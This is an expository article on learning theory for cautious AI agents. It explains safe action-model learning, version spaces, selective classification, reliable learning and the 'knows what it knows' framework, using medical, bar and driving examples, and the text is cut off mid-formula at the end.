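# Agents That Act Only on Effects They Are Certain Of, and the Cost of That Caution

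## What it means to act only on known effects

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It works from a description of what each action requires and what it changes. These descriptions are hard to write by hand, so researchers have built programs that learn them from records of past actions. A learned description may be wrong, and a plan that relies on it can break off halfway or end in an unwanted state. One remedy is to let the agent act only when the records establish what the result will be. If two explanations fit the records but predict different outcomes, the agent does not take the action. Learning theorists have studied the same policy since the 1980s in programs that sort cases into classes and may answer "I don't know".

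*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A planner chooses treatments for patients, and one option is a medicine that cures flu but causes an allergic reaction in people with a rare blood type. Suppose the planner learns about the medicine from old case notes, and none of the patients in them had the rare type. The notes establish that the medicine cures flu, but they fit two explanations equally well, that it never causes a reaction or that it causes one in patients with the rare type. Under both explanations, a patient with a common blood type recovers without a reaction, so a cautious planner prescribes the medicine. It withholds the medicine from a patient with the rare type because the explanations disagree about whether that patient would have a reaction.

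### The example in planning terms

Planners describe the world through fluents, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. Three are enough here: the patient has flu, the patient has the rare blood type, and the patient is having an allergic reaction. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so three fluents give six literals. A state specifies whether each fluent is true or false, so there are eight possible states.

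An action has preconditions, the literals that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, the literals it makes true. Mordoch and colleagues write the flu treatment in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems. Its one precondition is that the patient has flu. One effect, that the patient no longer has flu, occurs every time. The allergic reaction is a conditional effect, which occurs only if a condition called the antecedent holds when the patient takes the medicine. Here the antecedent is that the patient has the rare blood type. Any fluent that the effects don't change keeps its value, so the patient's blood type is the same afterwards. An action model consists of the preconditions and effects of all the actions.

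A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal, itself a set of literals, holds at the end. A trajectory records an executed plan as alternating states and actions. For example, a case note might describe a patient with flu, the common blood type and no reaction, who is given the medicine and then has no flu, the same blood type and still no reaction. If the record is accurate and the same action in the same state always has the same result, as this branch of planning usually assumes, that single note rules out a reaction in every patient who starts from the same state, but it gives no information about patients with the rare blood type.

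### Hypotheses, abstention and coverage

In the general setting of *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner has a hypothesis class before it sees any data. This class is a set of candidate functions from inputs to outputs. In the clinic, the input is the patient's state before treatment, and the output is whether the patient has a reaction afterwards. The class holds two hypotheses, "never a reaction" and "a reaction in the rare type".

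A problem is realizable if the true function belongs to the class. Only then does agreement among the remaining hypotheses prove that a prediction is correct. Mordoch and colleagues mention a variant of the example in which lack of sleep can also cause the reaction. If the medicine works that way and no earlier patient was short of sleep, both hypotheses in the class fit the data, but both are false. Both predict that a sleep-deprived patient with a common blood type will be fine, so the planner prescribes the medicine and the patient has the reaction.

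Abstaining means answering "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. For an agent, it means declining to act. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest that an abstention might trigger a conservative default policy or, in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, human intervention. In such fields, they argue, abstaining often does much less harm than a wrong prediction.

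Coverage is the share of cases in which the learner does not abstain. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) pairs it with risk, the average error on the cases the learner accepts. If 2 percent of the clinic's patients have the rare blood type and the planner abstains on exactly those, its coverage is 98 percent and its risk is zero.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance with a stated probability. Suppose the clinic's staff want to be 95 percent sure of at least 98 percent coverage, and don't know how common the rare type is. If it makes up 2 percent of patients or less, the planner can abstain on all of them and still have enough coverage. If it makes up more than 2 percent, the chance that m independent case notes all miss it is below 0.98 to the power m, which is under 5 percent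 for 150 notes. A single note about a rare-type patient decides between the two hypotheses, and the planner never abstains after that. So 150 notes are enough whatever the true frequency. In general, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) notes are enough for a tolerated abstention rate ε and a tolerated chance δ of falling short. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, use the same step to show that every commonly used action will appear in the records. Realistic classes contain far more than two hypotheses, so they need more notes.

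### Random and adversarial cases

The figure of 150 depends on the assumption that each patient is drawn independently from one fixed population, the same one that supplied the notes. The alternative in learning theory is that an adversary who knows the learner's method and history picks each new case to do the most damage.

Whether observations arrive at random or are chosen by an adversary can decide whether learning is possible at all. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of thresholds on the real line. A drug might, for instance, cause a reaction in everyone above some unknown dose, which can be any number between 0 and 1. After m observations, the learner is uncertain only about doses in the gap between the highest one tolerated and the lowest one that caused a reaction.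 If doses arrive at random, the learner soon rarely has to abstain. The next dose falls in the gap only if it is one of the two closest to the threshold, one on each side, among all m + 1 doses, which has a probability of at most 2/(m + 1). After 199 doses, that is at most 1 percent. But an adversary can pick a dose inside the gap every time, since there is always another number between two different numbers, so a cautious learner can go on abstaining forever. Guessing doesn't solve the problem, because for any fixed guessing rule the adversary can arrange a threshold that makes every guess wrong.

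Two measures of a hypothesis class capture the difference between random cases and cases chosen by an adversary. For learning from random cases, it is enough that the class has finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of one, because no threshold labels a low dose harmful and a higher one harmless. Limiting mistakes against an adversary requires finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes the adversary can force and is infinite for thresholds.

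Li and colleagues assume an adversary because an agent's own behaviour affects what it meets next, often in ways too complex to model. In a clinic, patients whom the planner turns away on Monday may be back on Tuesday, still ill. A planner that covers 98 percent of newcomers could end up facing a waiting room full of people it won't treat, even if no one means any harm. A bound that holds against an adversary also holds in this case. Yu and Blanchard study an intermediate setting, in which an adversary inserts cases into a random stream, and they distinguish adversaries who fix their insertions in advance from those who react to the learner.

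If the observations are noise-free and the problem is realizable, the order and frequency of cases affect how often a cautious agent abstains, but not whether its predictions are correct. For example, any prediction it makes for a patient with a common blood type is correct regardless of which other patients it sees.

### Certain, harmless, probable

Being certain of an effect is different from judging it acceptable. Suppose the planner receives a new case note in which a rare-type patient took the medicine and had an allergic reaction. Its model now predicts exactly what the medicine does to such patients. If the goal consists of the single literal "does not have flu", giving the medicine to the next rare-type patient is a valid plan, even though it will cause the predicted reaction. To prevent this, someone has to add "no allergic reaction" to the goal. But the goal governs only the final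 state, so if a second drug could clear the reaction, a plan might still cause it and then treat it. Ruling that out takes a constraint on every state along the way.

The planning literature nevertheless calls a model "safe" if its plans have the effects it predicts. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) call a plan safe if the agent can carry it out and it reaches the stated goal. Mordoch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other fields use the word differently, and that safe reinforcement learning often means keeping some measure of the state on the right side of a threshold. They argue that reliable predictions let a planner enforce ordinary safety requirements while it plans, with assurance that they will hold during execution. This seems right, but their introduction goes too far in adding that a safe model would never permit the flu medicine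 for a rare-type patient. By their own definition the true action model is safe, and it permits the treatment for anyone with flu. A planner would withhold the medicine from that patient only if an effect were unsettled or the goal excluded the reaction.

An effect can also be harmless but uncertain. If the fluents include whether the medicine leaves a bitter taste, and this can't be determined from the notes for some patients, a planner that must predict the whole next state will not treat those patients.

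Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often handles harm by limiting the expected amount. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, warns that such a limit does not guarantee safety on any individual run. A clinic that tolerated an average of one reaction per hundred patients could give the medicine to everyone if the rare type was rare enough.

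A planner that acts on confidence rather than certainty might put 99 percent probability on "never a reaction" and prescribe the medicine. The other 1 percent is the chance that this belief is wrong, not a rate of one reaction per hundred patients. If it is wrong, the first rare-type patient reacts. Some learners go further and deliberately test what they are unsure about. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a method that keeps a belief over candidate action models and picks the actions on which the candidates differ most, since those are the most informative. In the clinic that would mean giving the medicine to a rare-type patient to see whether a reaction follows. On six benchmark domains the method learned models that solved substantially more tasks than the baselines, even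 with noisy observations. Stern and Juba rule out experiments of this kind. They have in mind settings such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body, where replanning after a failure is probably impossible. Their learner uses only records of plans that already succeeded.

Cautious learners do use probability, but to describe how useful they will be. El-Yaniv and Wiener demand zero error with certainty, and promise good coverage only with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples. Likewise, the 5 percent in the 150-note calculation is the chance of turning too many patients away, not of harming one. Li and colleagues are less strict because their framework also has to handle noisy observations. They allow a probability δ that a whole run fails because of an inaccurate prediction.

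### The model that permits nothing

An agent can trivially meet any of these guarantees by always abstaining. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) calls a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", and notes that an algorithm can achieve this by looking at no examples and answering "I don't know" to everything. The paper therefore also requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstain on less than a fraction ε of cases. For example, a program that has learned the tax office's definition of a dependent may answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives are all dead, as long as it handles ordinary families.

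Wherever researchers require certainty, an agent can trivially meet the requirement by doing nothing. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's work, rejecting every input gives zero risk. In Stern and Juba's planner, a learner with no trajectories produces a model with no actions, which is perfectly safe but solves no problems. A clinic using that model would treat nobody, and its patients would still have flu. The safety guarantee would still hold because it covers only the actions an agent takes.

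A guarantee of this kind therefore needs a second number that measures how often the agent can still act, and the right number depends on the setting. Coverage, the share of cases the agent acts on, works when cases come from a fixed population. An adversary's cases don't, so Li and colleagues limit the total number of abstentions over a run. For action models, Mordoch and colleagues report precondition recall. Of the states in which an action is truly applicable, this is the share in which the learned model also permits it. Even when recall is high for single actions, a planner can fail to find a plan, because a plan needs all of its steps. If a treatment takes ten steps and the model permits each in 98 percent of the states where it would work, all ten are available only about 82 percent of the time, assuming the gaps are independent. The planner can sometimes find a way around a missing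 step, so Stern and Juba measure the probability that it finds a complete plan for a new, solvable problem.

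## Certainty as agreement among all remaining hypotheses

The clinic's planner had two hypotheses, and a single note about a rare-type patient was enough to rule one out. Most learners start with far more, sometimes billions, and rule them out gradually. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every observation so far. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in 1977 and published the standard algorithm for maintaining a version space in 1982.

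A prediction is certain exactly when every hypothesis in the version space makes it. If the problem is realizable and the observations are accurate, the true hypothesis always stays in the version space, so anything that all the hypotheses there agree on must be correct. A single mistaken record can break this guarantee by removing the true hypothesis. If two of the remaining hypotheses disagree about a new case, either could be true, since both fit everything the learner has seen, and whichever answer the learner gives might be wrong.

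El-Yaniv and Wiener build on this argument to prove that no learner with guaranteed zero error can have higher coverage than one that abstains only where hypotheses in the version space disagree. For a rival learner that answers "yes" on a case where one remaining hypothesis predicts "no", they construct a world in which that hypothesis is true and the disputed case turns up occasionally. The rival has some chance of receiving exactly the same records in that world, and it would then give the same "yes" and be wrong. Researchers call the optimal policy perfect selective classification. It differs from the common heuristic of abstaining when a confidence score falls below some cutoff.

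A learner can follow this policy without listing its hypotheses. It adds the new case to its records with the answer "yes" and looks for a hypothesis that fits all the records, then tries again with the answer "no". If it finds one both times, it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that both checks are quick for linear classifiers, which separate the two answers with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

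### Boundaries and the elimination algorithm

For some hypothesis classes, the learner can represent the whole version space by its two boundaries. One hypothesis is more pessimistic than another if it predicts "yes" in only some of the cases where the other does. The lower boundary consists of the most pessimistic hypotheses that fit the observations, and the upper boundary consists of the most optimistic. As Aineto and Scala explain in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), the version space is everything on or between these boundaries. So a "yes" is certain if every hypothesis on the lower boundary predicts it, and a "no" is certain if every hypothesis on the upper boundary predicts it.

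Suppose a drug works exactly when certain facts about the patient all hold, and a clinic wants to learn which facts. It records four fluents: whether the patient has flu, started treatment early, is an adult, and smokes. These give 16 possible states. The drug actually works for anyone with flu who starts treatment early, but the learner doesn't know this. Each hypothesis is a conjunction, a list of literals that must all hold for the drug to work. A conjunction can require each fluent to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possibilities. Adding the hypothesis that the drug never works brings the total to 82.

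The elimination algorithm tracks only the lower boundary. It starts with all eight literals, including contradictory pairs such as "adult" and "not adult", so at first it outputs "no" for every patient. Whenever the drug works for a patient, the algorithm deletes every literal that was false of that patient, because the drug evidently doesn't require it. It ignores failures. If the first success is an adult non-smoker with flu who started early, four literals remain: flu, early, adult and not a smoker. If the next success is an adult smoker with flu who started early, the algorithm also deletes "not a smoker".

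A "yes" from this algorithm is never wrong. The literals that the drug requires hold in every success, so the algorithm never deletes them. Any patient who satisfies the whole list therefore satisfies the drug's requirements. A "no" can be wrong because the list may still contain literals that don't matter. After the two successes above, the algorithm answers "no" for a child with flu who starts early, although the drug would work.

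To be certain of a "no", the learner has to use the failures. Aineto and Scala give the rules for this, which they devised for learning the preconditions of actions. The upper boundary starts as the empty list, which predicts "yes" for everybody. When the drug fails, at least one literal in the lower boundary that was false of that patient must be a real requirement. If there is only one such literal, the learner adds it to the upper boundary. If there are several, the upper boundary splits into alternatives, and later successes remove those that turn out to be wrong. Five records are enough to settle the example:

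| Record | Drug | Lower boundary | Upper boundary | Hypotheses left | Undecided states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | All eight literals | No literals | 82 | 16 |
| Adult non-smoker, flu, early | Works | Flu, early, adult, not a smoker | No literals | 16 | 15 |
| Adult smoker, flu, early | Works | Flu, early, adult | No literals | 8 | 14 |
| Adult non-smoker, no flu, early | Fails | Flu, early, adult | Flu | 4 | 6 |
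| Child non-smoker, flu, late | Fails | Flu, early, adult | "Flu, early" or "flu, adult" | 3 | 4 |
| Child non-smoker, flu, early | Works | Flu, early | Flu, early | 1 | 0 |

The child who started late could have failed to benefit because of the late start or because of age, so the upper boundary splits at that point. For conjunctions, the lower boundary never contains more than one hypothesis, but the upper boundary can come to contain many.

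### One-sided certainty

A learner has one-sided certainty if only one of its two answers is guaranteed to be correct, as with the elimination algorithm's "yes". A guaranteed "yes" is often enough for an agent deciding whether to act, because the agent holds back both when the answer is "no" and when it doesn't know.

It also takes far less data. Suppose the clinic records twenty fluents, which gives 1,048,576 states and about 3.5 billion conjunctions. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits m random records with probability below (1 − ε)^m. Summing over a class of size |F| shows that (ln |F| + ln(1/δ))/ε records are enough to remove all such hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 2 percent and δ = 5 percent, that comes to 1,249 records. The elimination algorithm never gives a wrong "yes", and because its list is one of the hypotheses that fit, after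 1,249 records it very probably gives a wrong "no" on at most 2 percent of patients.

Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves a sharper result for classes in which the overlap of any two hypotheses is also a hypothesis. Conjunctions have this property, since a patient satisfies two lists exactly when they satisfy the combined list. In such classes, the error of the most pessimistic hypothesis that fits m records is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m, where d is the VC dimension, which is 20 for conjunctions of twenty fluents. Even a learner that gives up one-sided certainty altogether can improve on this guarantee by at most a constant factor in general.

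Certainty about both answers can take far more examples. If the drug never works, every record is a failure, and each failure settles only the state it describes, because a conjunction of all twenty facts about a patient in any unrecorded state still fits the data. After 1,249 failures the learner is certain about at most 1,249 of the million or so states. If all states are equally common, it abstains on more than 99.8 percent of new patients. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a similar class, in which the answer is "yes" for exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that must be certain may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples to finish learning, while one that guesses "no" until it is wrong makes only one mistake.

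Hanneke's bound for certainty about both answers has the same form, but with the star number in place of the VC dimension. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a reference hypothesis and, for each case, another hypothesis that differs from the reference on that case and no other in the set. For conjunctions of twenty fluents, the reference can be "never works", and each state has a conjunction that is true only there. The star number is therefore the number of states, 1,048,576, while the VC dimension is 20.

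### Reliable and probably useful learning

Rivest and Sloan required a learner to be certain whenever it answers yes or no, and to abstain only rarely. They found a way to do this for complicated concepts, using a teacher who breaks the concept into simple steps and teaches one per lesson. To teach who counts as a dependent for tax purposes, for example, the teacher might start with "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and then teach combinations of these. Each step joins two earlier items with "and" or "or", so the number of candidates, K, is manageable. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples and answers only if they all agree.

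The remaining candidates for a step can all be accurate and still disagree too often, because K candidates can err on K different sets of cases. For a program with l steps, Rivest and Sloan therefore require each remaining candidate to be wrong on at most ε/(lK) of cases. Even if the errors never overlap, the candidates for one step then disagree on at most ε/l of cases, and the whole program abstains on at most ε. The data required grows at least in proportion to K, whereas in ordinary learning it grows only with the logarithm of K. This is practical when K is small. When the program abstains, it can also identify the step responsible, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that step. But the method needs someone who already understands the concept well enough to break it into steps.

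Without such a teacher, a reliable learner may need too many examples even for simple classes. Such a learner has to combine one-sided certainty about "yes" with one-sided certainty about "no", and *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error* (Kivinen, 1995) covers both. The doctoral thesis *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (Kivinen, 1992) had shown that monotone conjunctions, which contain no negated literals, cannot be learned reliably from a number of examples polynomial in the number of fluents. The difficulty is again the certain "no". Suppose exactly ten of twenty fluents are true for every patient, and the drug works for none of them. The learner then needs a separate record for each possible state, because the conjunction of one patient's ten true fluents excludes every other state. There are 184,756 such states, and the number grows exponentially with the number of fluents.

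For rectangles, Kivinen showed that no finite number of examples is enough. A rectangle here is a range for each of two or more measurements, and a case is a "yes" if it falls inside all the ranges. Suppose the clinic has always given lower doses to heavier patients, so that its records lie on a falling line when it plots dose against weight. Any new point on that line fits inside a small rectangle that contains none of the recorded points. If every record so far is a "no", the learner can't rule out that rectangle and has to abstain on every patient it hasn't already seen, where an ordinary learner would correctly answer "no".

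This depends on an awkward distribution, but Kivinen found that the number of examples needed stays high under a uniform one too. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) reports that the number is still exponential for rectangles, and that results like this led most researchers to abandon reliable and probably useful learning by the early 1990s. They turned to probably approximately correct learning, in which the learner always answers and is allowed a small error rate.

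Hopkins and colleagues show that linear classifiers have the same problem. If cases are spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, a reliable learner needs about (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) examples to reduce abstention to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on d. With nine measurements and a target of 1 percent, the formula gives 100⁵, or ten billion, examples. The geometry is similar to that of the rectangles. If every record is a "no", the learner is certain only within the convex hull of the recorded points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Any point outside that shape could still be a "yes", because a flat cut can separate a thin cap containing it from all the records. In high dimensions, most of the ball's volume lies close to its surface.

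Their remedy is to give the learner more information than "yes" or "no". If it can also find out which of two cases is further towards "yes", the requirement falls to roughly d/ε for a wide range of distributions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Certainty then requires only slightly more than ordinary learning does. In the clinic, this would mean asking which of two patients responded more strongly, and the answers would have to be accurate.

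### A bound on coverage

For a finite hypothesis class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the cases are distributed. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that abstains wherever its version space disagrees has coverage of at least

1 − (1/m) × (M ln 2 + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of records and M is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible cases, whichever is smaller.

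If a set of hypotheses agrees on less than a fraction 1 − ε of cases, all of them can remain after m records only if every record falls where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Sets that agree on exactly the same cases can be counted together, because the calculation depends only on where the records fall. This leaves at most 2^M possibilities, where M is the smaller of the number of hypotheses and the number of cases. The chance that the learner ends up with any such set is therefore at most 2^M (1 − ε)^m, and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. In ordinary learning, the calculation counts single hypotheses instead of sets, so the bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm.

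In the example with four fluents there are 82 hypotheses but only 16 states, so M is 16. For δ = 5 percent, M ln 2 + ln(1/δ) is 11.09 + 3.00 = 14.09, so coverage of 98 percent takes 14.09/0.02, or 705 records. With twenty fluents M is 1,048,576 and the bound is about 36 million records, while the elimination algorithm needs 1,249 to reach the same standard with one-sided certainty. The bound somewhat overestimates the number needed. If the states are equally common and the drug never works, the learner has to see 98 percent of them, which takes about 4.1 million random records, still more than three thousand times as many as the elimination algorithm needs.

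El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that no general bound for finite classes can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a class in which each hypothesis predicts "yes" for a single case, and a distribution under which the learner often fails to see enough of those cases.

For infinite hypothesis classes, there may be no guarantee of coverage. In one example with linear classifiers in the plane, the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line passes between them. Because the arcs bulge, a line can cut off any single new point on either arc and still leave every recorded point on its correct side. The remaining hypotheses therefore disagree about every new point, and coverage is zero after any finite number of records, even though the VC dimension is only 3 and an ordinary learner would quickly become accurate.

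### The disagreement coefficient

The two arcs are an extreme case, and coverage can grow quickly with other distributions. The disagreement region is the set of cases on which at least two remaining hypotheses differ, so its probability is how often the learner abstains. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this region's size relative to the hypotheses' individual errors.

Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, define the disagreement coefficient using the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of cases. They divide the probability that any of these hypotheses disagree on a random case by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r above a chosen minimum, or 1 if that is greater. If the coefficient is θ and every remaining hypothesis has an error of at most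 r, the learner abstains on at most θr of cases.

For a threshold on doses, the coefficient is 2. Hypotheses with error at most r put the threshold slightly too high or too low, so they disagree only within a strip of probability r on each side of the true threshold. In the example where the drug never works and N states are equally common, each state has a conjunction that is wrong only there, with an error of 1/N. These conjunctions disagree about every state, so the coefficient can be as high as N.

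For linear classifiers, the coefficient depends heavily on the setup. If the dividing surface must pass through the centre and cases are uniform on the surface of a sphere in k dimensions, the coefficient is within a factor of 4 of π√k, unless the chosen minimum for r is large. In a hundred dimensions, π√k is about 31, so once every remaining hypothesis errs on at most 0.1 percent of cases, the learner abstains on about 3 percent, to within the same factor of 4. The difficulty with the classifiers studied by Hopkins and colleagues came from surfaces that cut off thin caps, which surfaces through the centre can't do.

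The coefficient depends on the true hypothesis and the distribution, neither of which is available to the learner. The learner can instead find the smallest subset of its own records that leaves the same version space. In the drug example, four of the five records are enough, since the first success adds nothing to the others. Wiener and colleagues prove that the size of this subset and the disagreement coefficient are always within a factor of the VC dimension of each other, up to logarithmic terms. Hanneke shows that the abstention rate after m records is at most a constant times (n + ln(1/δ))/m, where n is the largest size the subset has reached so far, so coverage must be high if only a few records matter. El-Yaniv and Wiener apply similar reasoning to linear classifiers when the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. In a fixed number of dimensions, the subset grows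 only as a power of log m, so coverage approaches 100 percent as m grows.

Hanneke devised the coefficient for active learning, in which the learner sees many cases and requests the answers to some of them. A standard algorithm requests answers only for cases in the disagreement region and infers the rest, so it needs fewer answers when coverage is better.

### When new cases come from elsewhere

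All these coverage figures assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the records. Correctness doesn't need this assumption, as long as the true hypothesis is the same for both. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, point out that the predictions stay correct even if the two distributions have no cases in common. Many earlier theories give no useful guarantee in that situation, because they bound the average error using a measure of the distance between the distributions, which is then at its maximum.

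Suppose a drug causes a reaction above a dose of 0.5, and a clinic has records of doses spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. From these records, a learner narrows the threshold to a gap of width 0.003 around 0.5, so it abstains on 0.5 percent of further doses from the same range. A second clinic uses only doses below 0.2 or above 0.8, outside the recorded range, but the learner is certain about all of them. A third clinic uses only doses between 0.49 and 0.51, well within the recorded range, and the learner abstains on 15 percent of them. It makes no mistakes at any of the clinics. It would make mistakes if the third clinic switched to a formulation with a lower threshold, because the true hypothesis would have changed.

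Balcan and colleagues adapt the disagreement coefficient to measure this effect. They use the training distribution to define which hypotheses are close to the true one, and the new distribution to measure the region where those hypotheses disagree. For the third clinic, the adapted coefficient Θ is 60 instead of 2. If there are enough records that every remaining hypothesis has a training error of at most ε, coverage on the new distribution is at least 1 − Θε − δ. The coefficient isn't symmetric, so learning at one clinic and moving to another can be much easier than the reverse.

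A stream may also mix random cases with cases chosen by an adversary. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) assume that the learner sees the correct answer after each round but never finds out which cases were random. They count every wrong prediction and every abstention on a random case. Earlier work had shown that a learner that knows the distribution of the random cases can keep this total to about d² log T over T rounds, where d is the VC dimension. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the total can be at least of order √T, even when the VC dimension is one. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own set of cases, and only one block is truly random. Because the learner can't tell which block is random, each round adds about 1/√T to the total on average, whether the learner abstains or predicts.

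Abstaining wherever the version space disagrees still produces no wrong predictions in this setting, but with the two arcs it means abstaining on every random case. Edelman and Goel get a much lower total of mistakes and abstentions by letting the learner predict without certainty, but only when a mistake would greatly reduce a score that measures the remaining uncertainty. This limits the number of mistakes. For linear classifiers in the plane, the expected total is of order T^(2/3) for any distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is on the scale of ten thousand.

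## Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

Li and colleagues named their model KWIK, for "knows what it knows". It requires every prediction to be accurate and limits how many times the learner can abstain over a whole run, even if an adversary chooses the cases. They devised it to capture a feature shared by several efficient exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning, which keep track of what they have learned accurately and what they haven't.

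### The protocol

Before a run starts, the learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true function from the class, and it may pick the worst one for this learner. Then these steps repeat:

1. The environment chooses an input, again possibly the worst one, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", written ⊥.
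3. A prediction must be within ε of the true output. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no feedback after predicting.
4. After answering ⊥, the learner observes the output. The observation can be noisy. For example, the learner may have to predict a coin's probability of heads but see only the result of one toss.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. A run may include at most B(ε, δ) abstentions. This limit, called the KWIK bound, should ideally grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class. If the outputs are "yes" and "no" and there is no noise, an accurate prediction is a correct one, and a learner can achieve a δ of zero.

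The bound on abstentions doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A learner with a bound of 50 abstains at most 50 times, whether it sees a thousand inputs or a billion. But the abstentions can come late, because an adversary can hold back an unfamiliar input indefinitely.

Without noise, a learner that predicts only when all the hypotheses in its version space agree would learn nothing from feedback on its predictions. Those hypotheses all give the same output, so observing that output would not rule any of them out.

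### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. It abstains the first time each input appears, stores the output, and gives that output whenever the input comes back. It therefore abstains at most once for each possible input.

The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses in a finite class H that fit the data so far, and abstains whenever their predictions differ. The correct output, revealed after each abstention, rules out at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

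Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two are but wants to predict each evening whether there will be a fight. If there are three patrons, Ana, Ben and Cal, there are six hypotheses. The instigator comes first in the table, so "Ben/Ana" means that Ben starts fights and Ana prevents them. The actual instigator is Cal, and the peacemaker is Ana.

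| Evening | Present | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Answer | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana/Ben, Ana/Cal | ⊥ | No fight | Ben/Ana, Ben/Cal, Cal/Ana, Cal/Ben |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | Ben/Cal | ⊥ | No fight | Ben/Ana, Cal/Ana, Cal/Ben |
| 3 | Ana, Cal | Cal/Ben | ⊥ | No fight | Ben/Ana, Cal/Ana |
| 4 | Ben, Cal | Ben/Ana, Cal/Ana | Fight | Fight | Ben/Ana, Cal/Ana |
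| 5 | Ben | Ben/Ana | ⊥ | No fight | Cal/Ana |

On the fourth evening the learner correctly predicts a fight, although it has never seen one and still doesn't know who the instigator is. After the fifth evening it has abstained four times, one fewer than the bound of five, and it never abstains again. No order of evenings could force a fifth abstention here, because the first abstention always removes at least two of the six hypotheses.

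With twenty patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times, while memorization might abstain once for each of the 1,048,576 possible groups of patrons. Memorization has the better bound for other classes. In the drug example, there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions of twenty fluents but only 1,048,576 states to memorize.

### Infinite classes and noisy observations

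Enumeration gives no bound for an infinite class, but the structure of the class may give one. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d input numbers, with unknown weights and no noise. The learner stores each input it abstains on, along with the output. If a new input is a linear combination of stored inputs, its output is the same combination of the stored outputs, whatever the weights are. Otherwise the learner abstains. The stored inputs are therefore linearly independent, so there can be at most d of them, and the KWIK bound is d.

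Li and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that repeatedly travels to the same destination and can take any of three routes. Each road segment has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know this. All three routes include four segments with features (1, 1, 1), and they differ in the rest:

| Route | Other segments | True cost |
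|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) twice | 12 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 |

The agent first takes the middle route, which has the fewest segments, and observes that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, and a segment with no features costs nothing. The agent therefore knows that the bottom route costs 14 without having driven it. It can't derive the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the learner answers ⊥ ("I don't know") for the top route.

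An ordinary regression program could pick weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit the observations perfectly and give an estimate of 14 for the top route. An agent that trusted this estimate would take the middle route forever and never find out that the top one has a lower true total.

A learner can also be certain about some inputs before it has identified the true function. Suppose it must predict the distance from any position on a map to a hidden point. Two observed distances usually leave two candidates for the hidden point, one on each side of the line through the two observed positions. Both candidates are equally far from any position on that line, so the learner can already predict distances there. For any other position it abstains once more, and the third distance identifies the hidden point.

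With noise, a single observation no longer rules anything out, and "certain" comes to mean certain up to the failure probability δ. To predict a coin's probability of heads to within ε, a learner can abstain on the first

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

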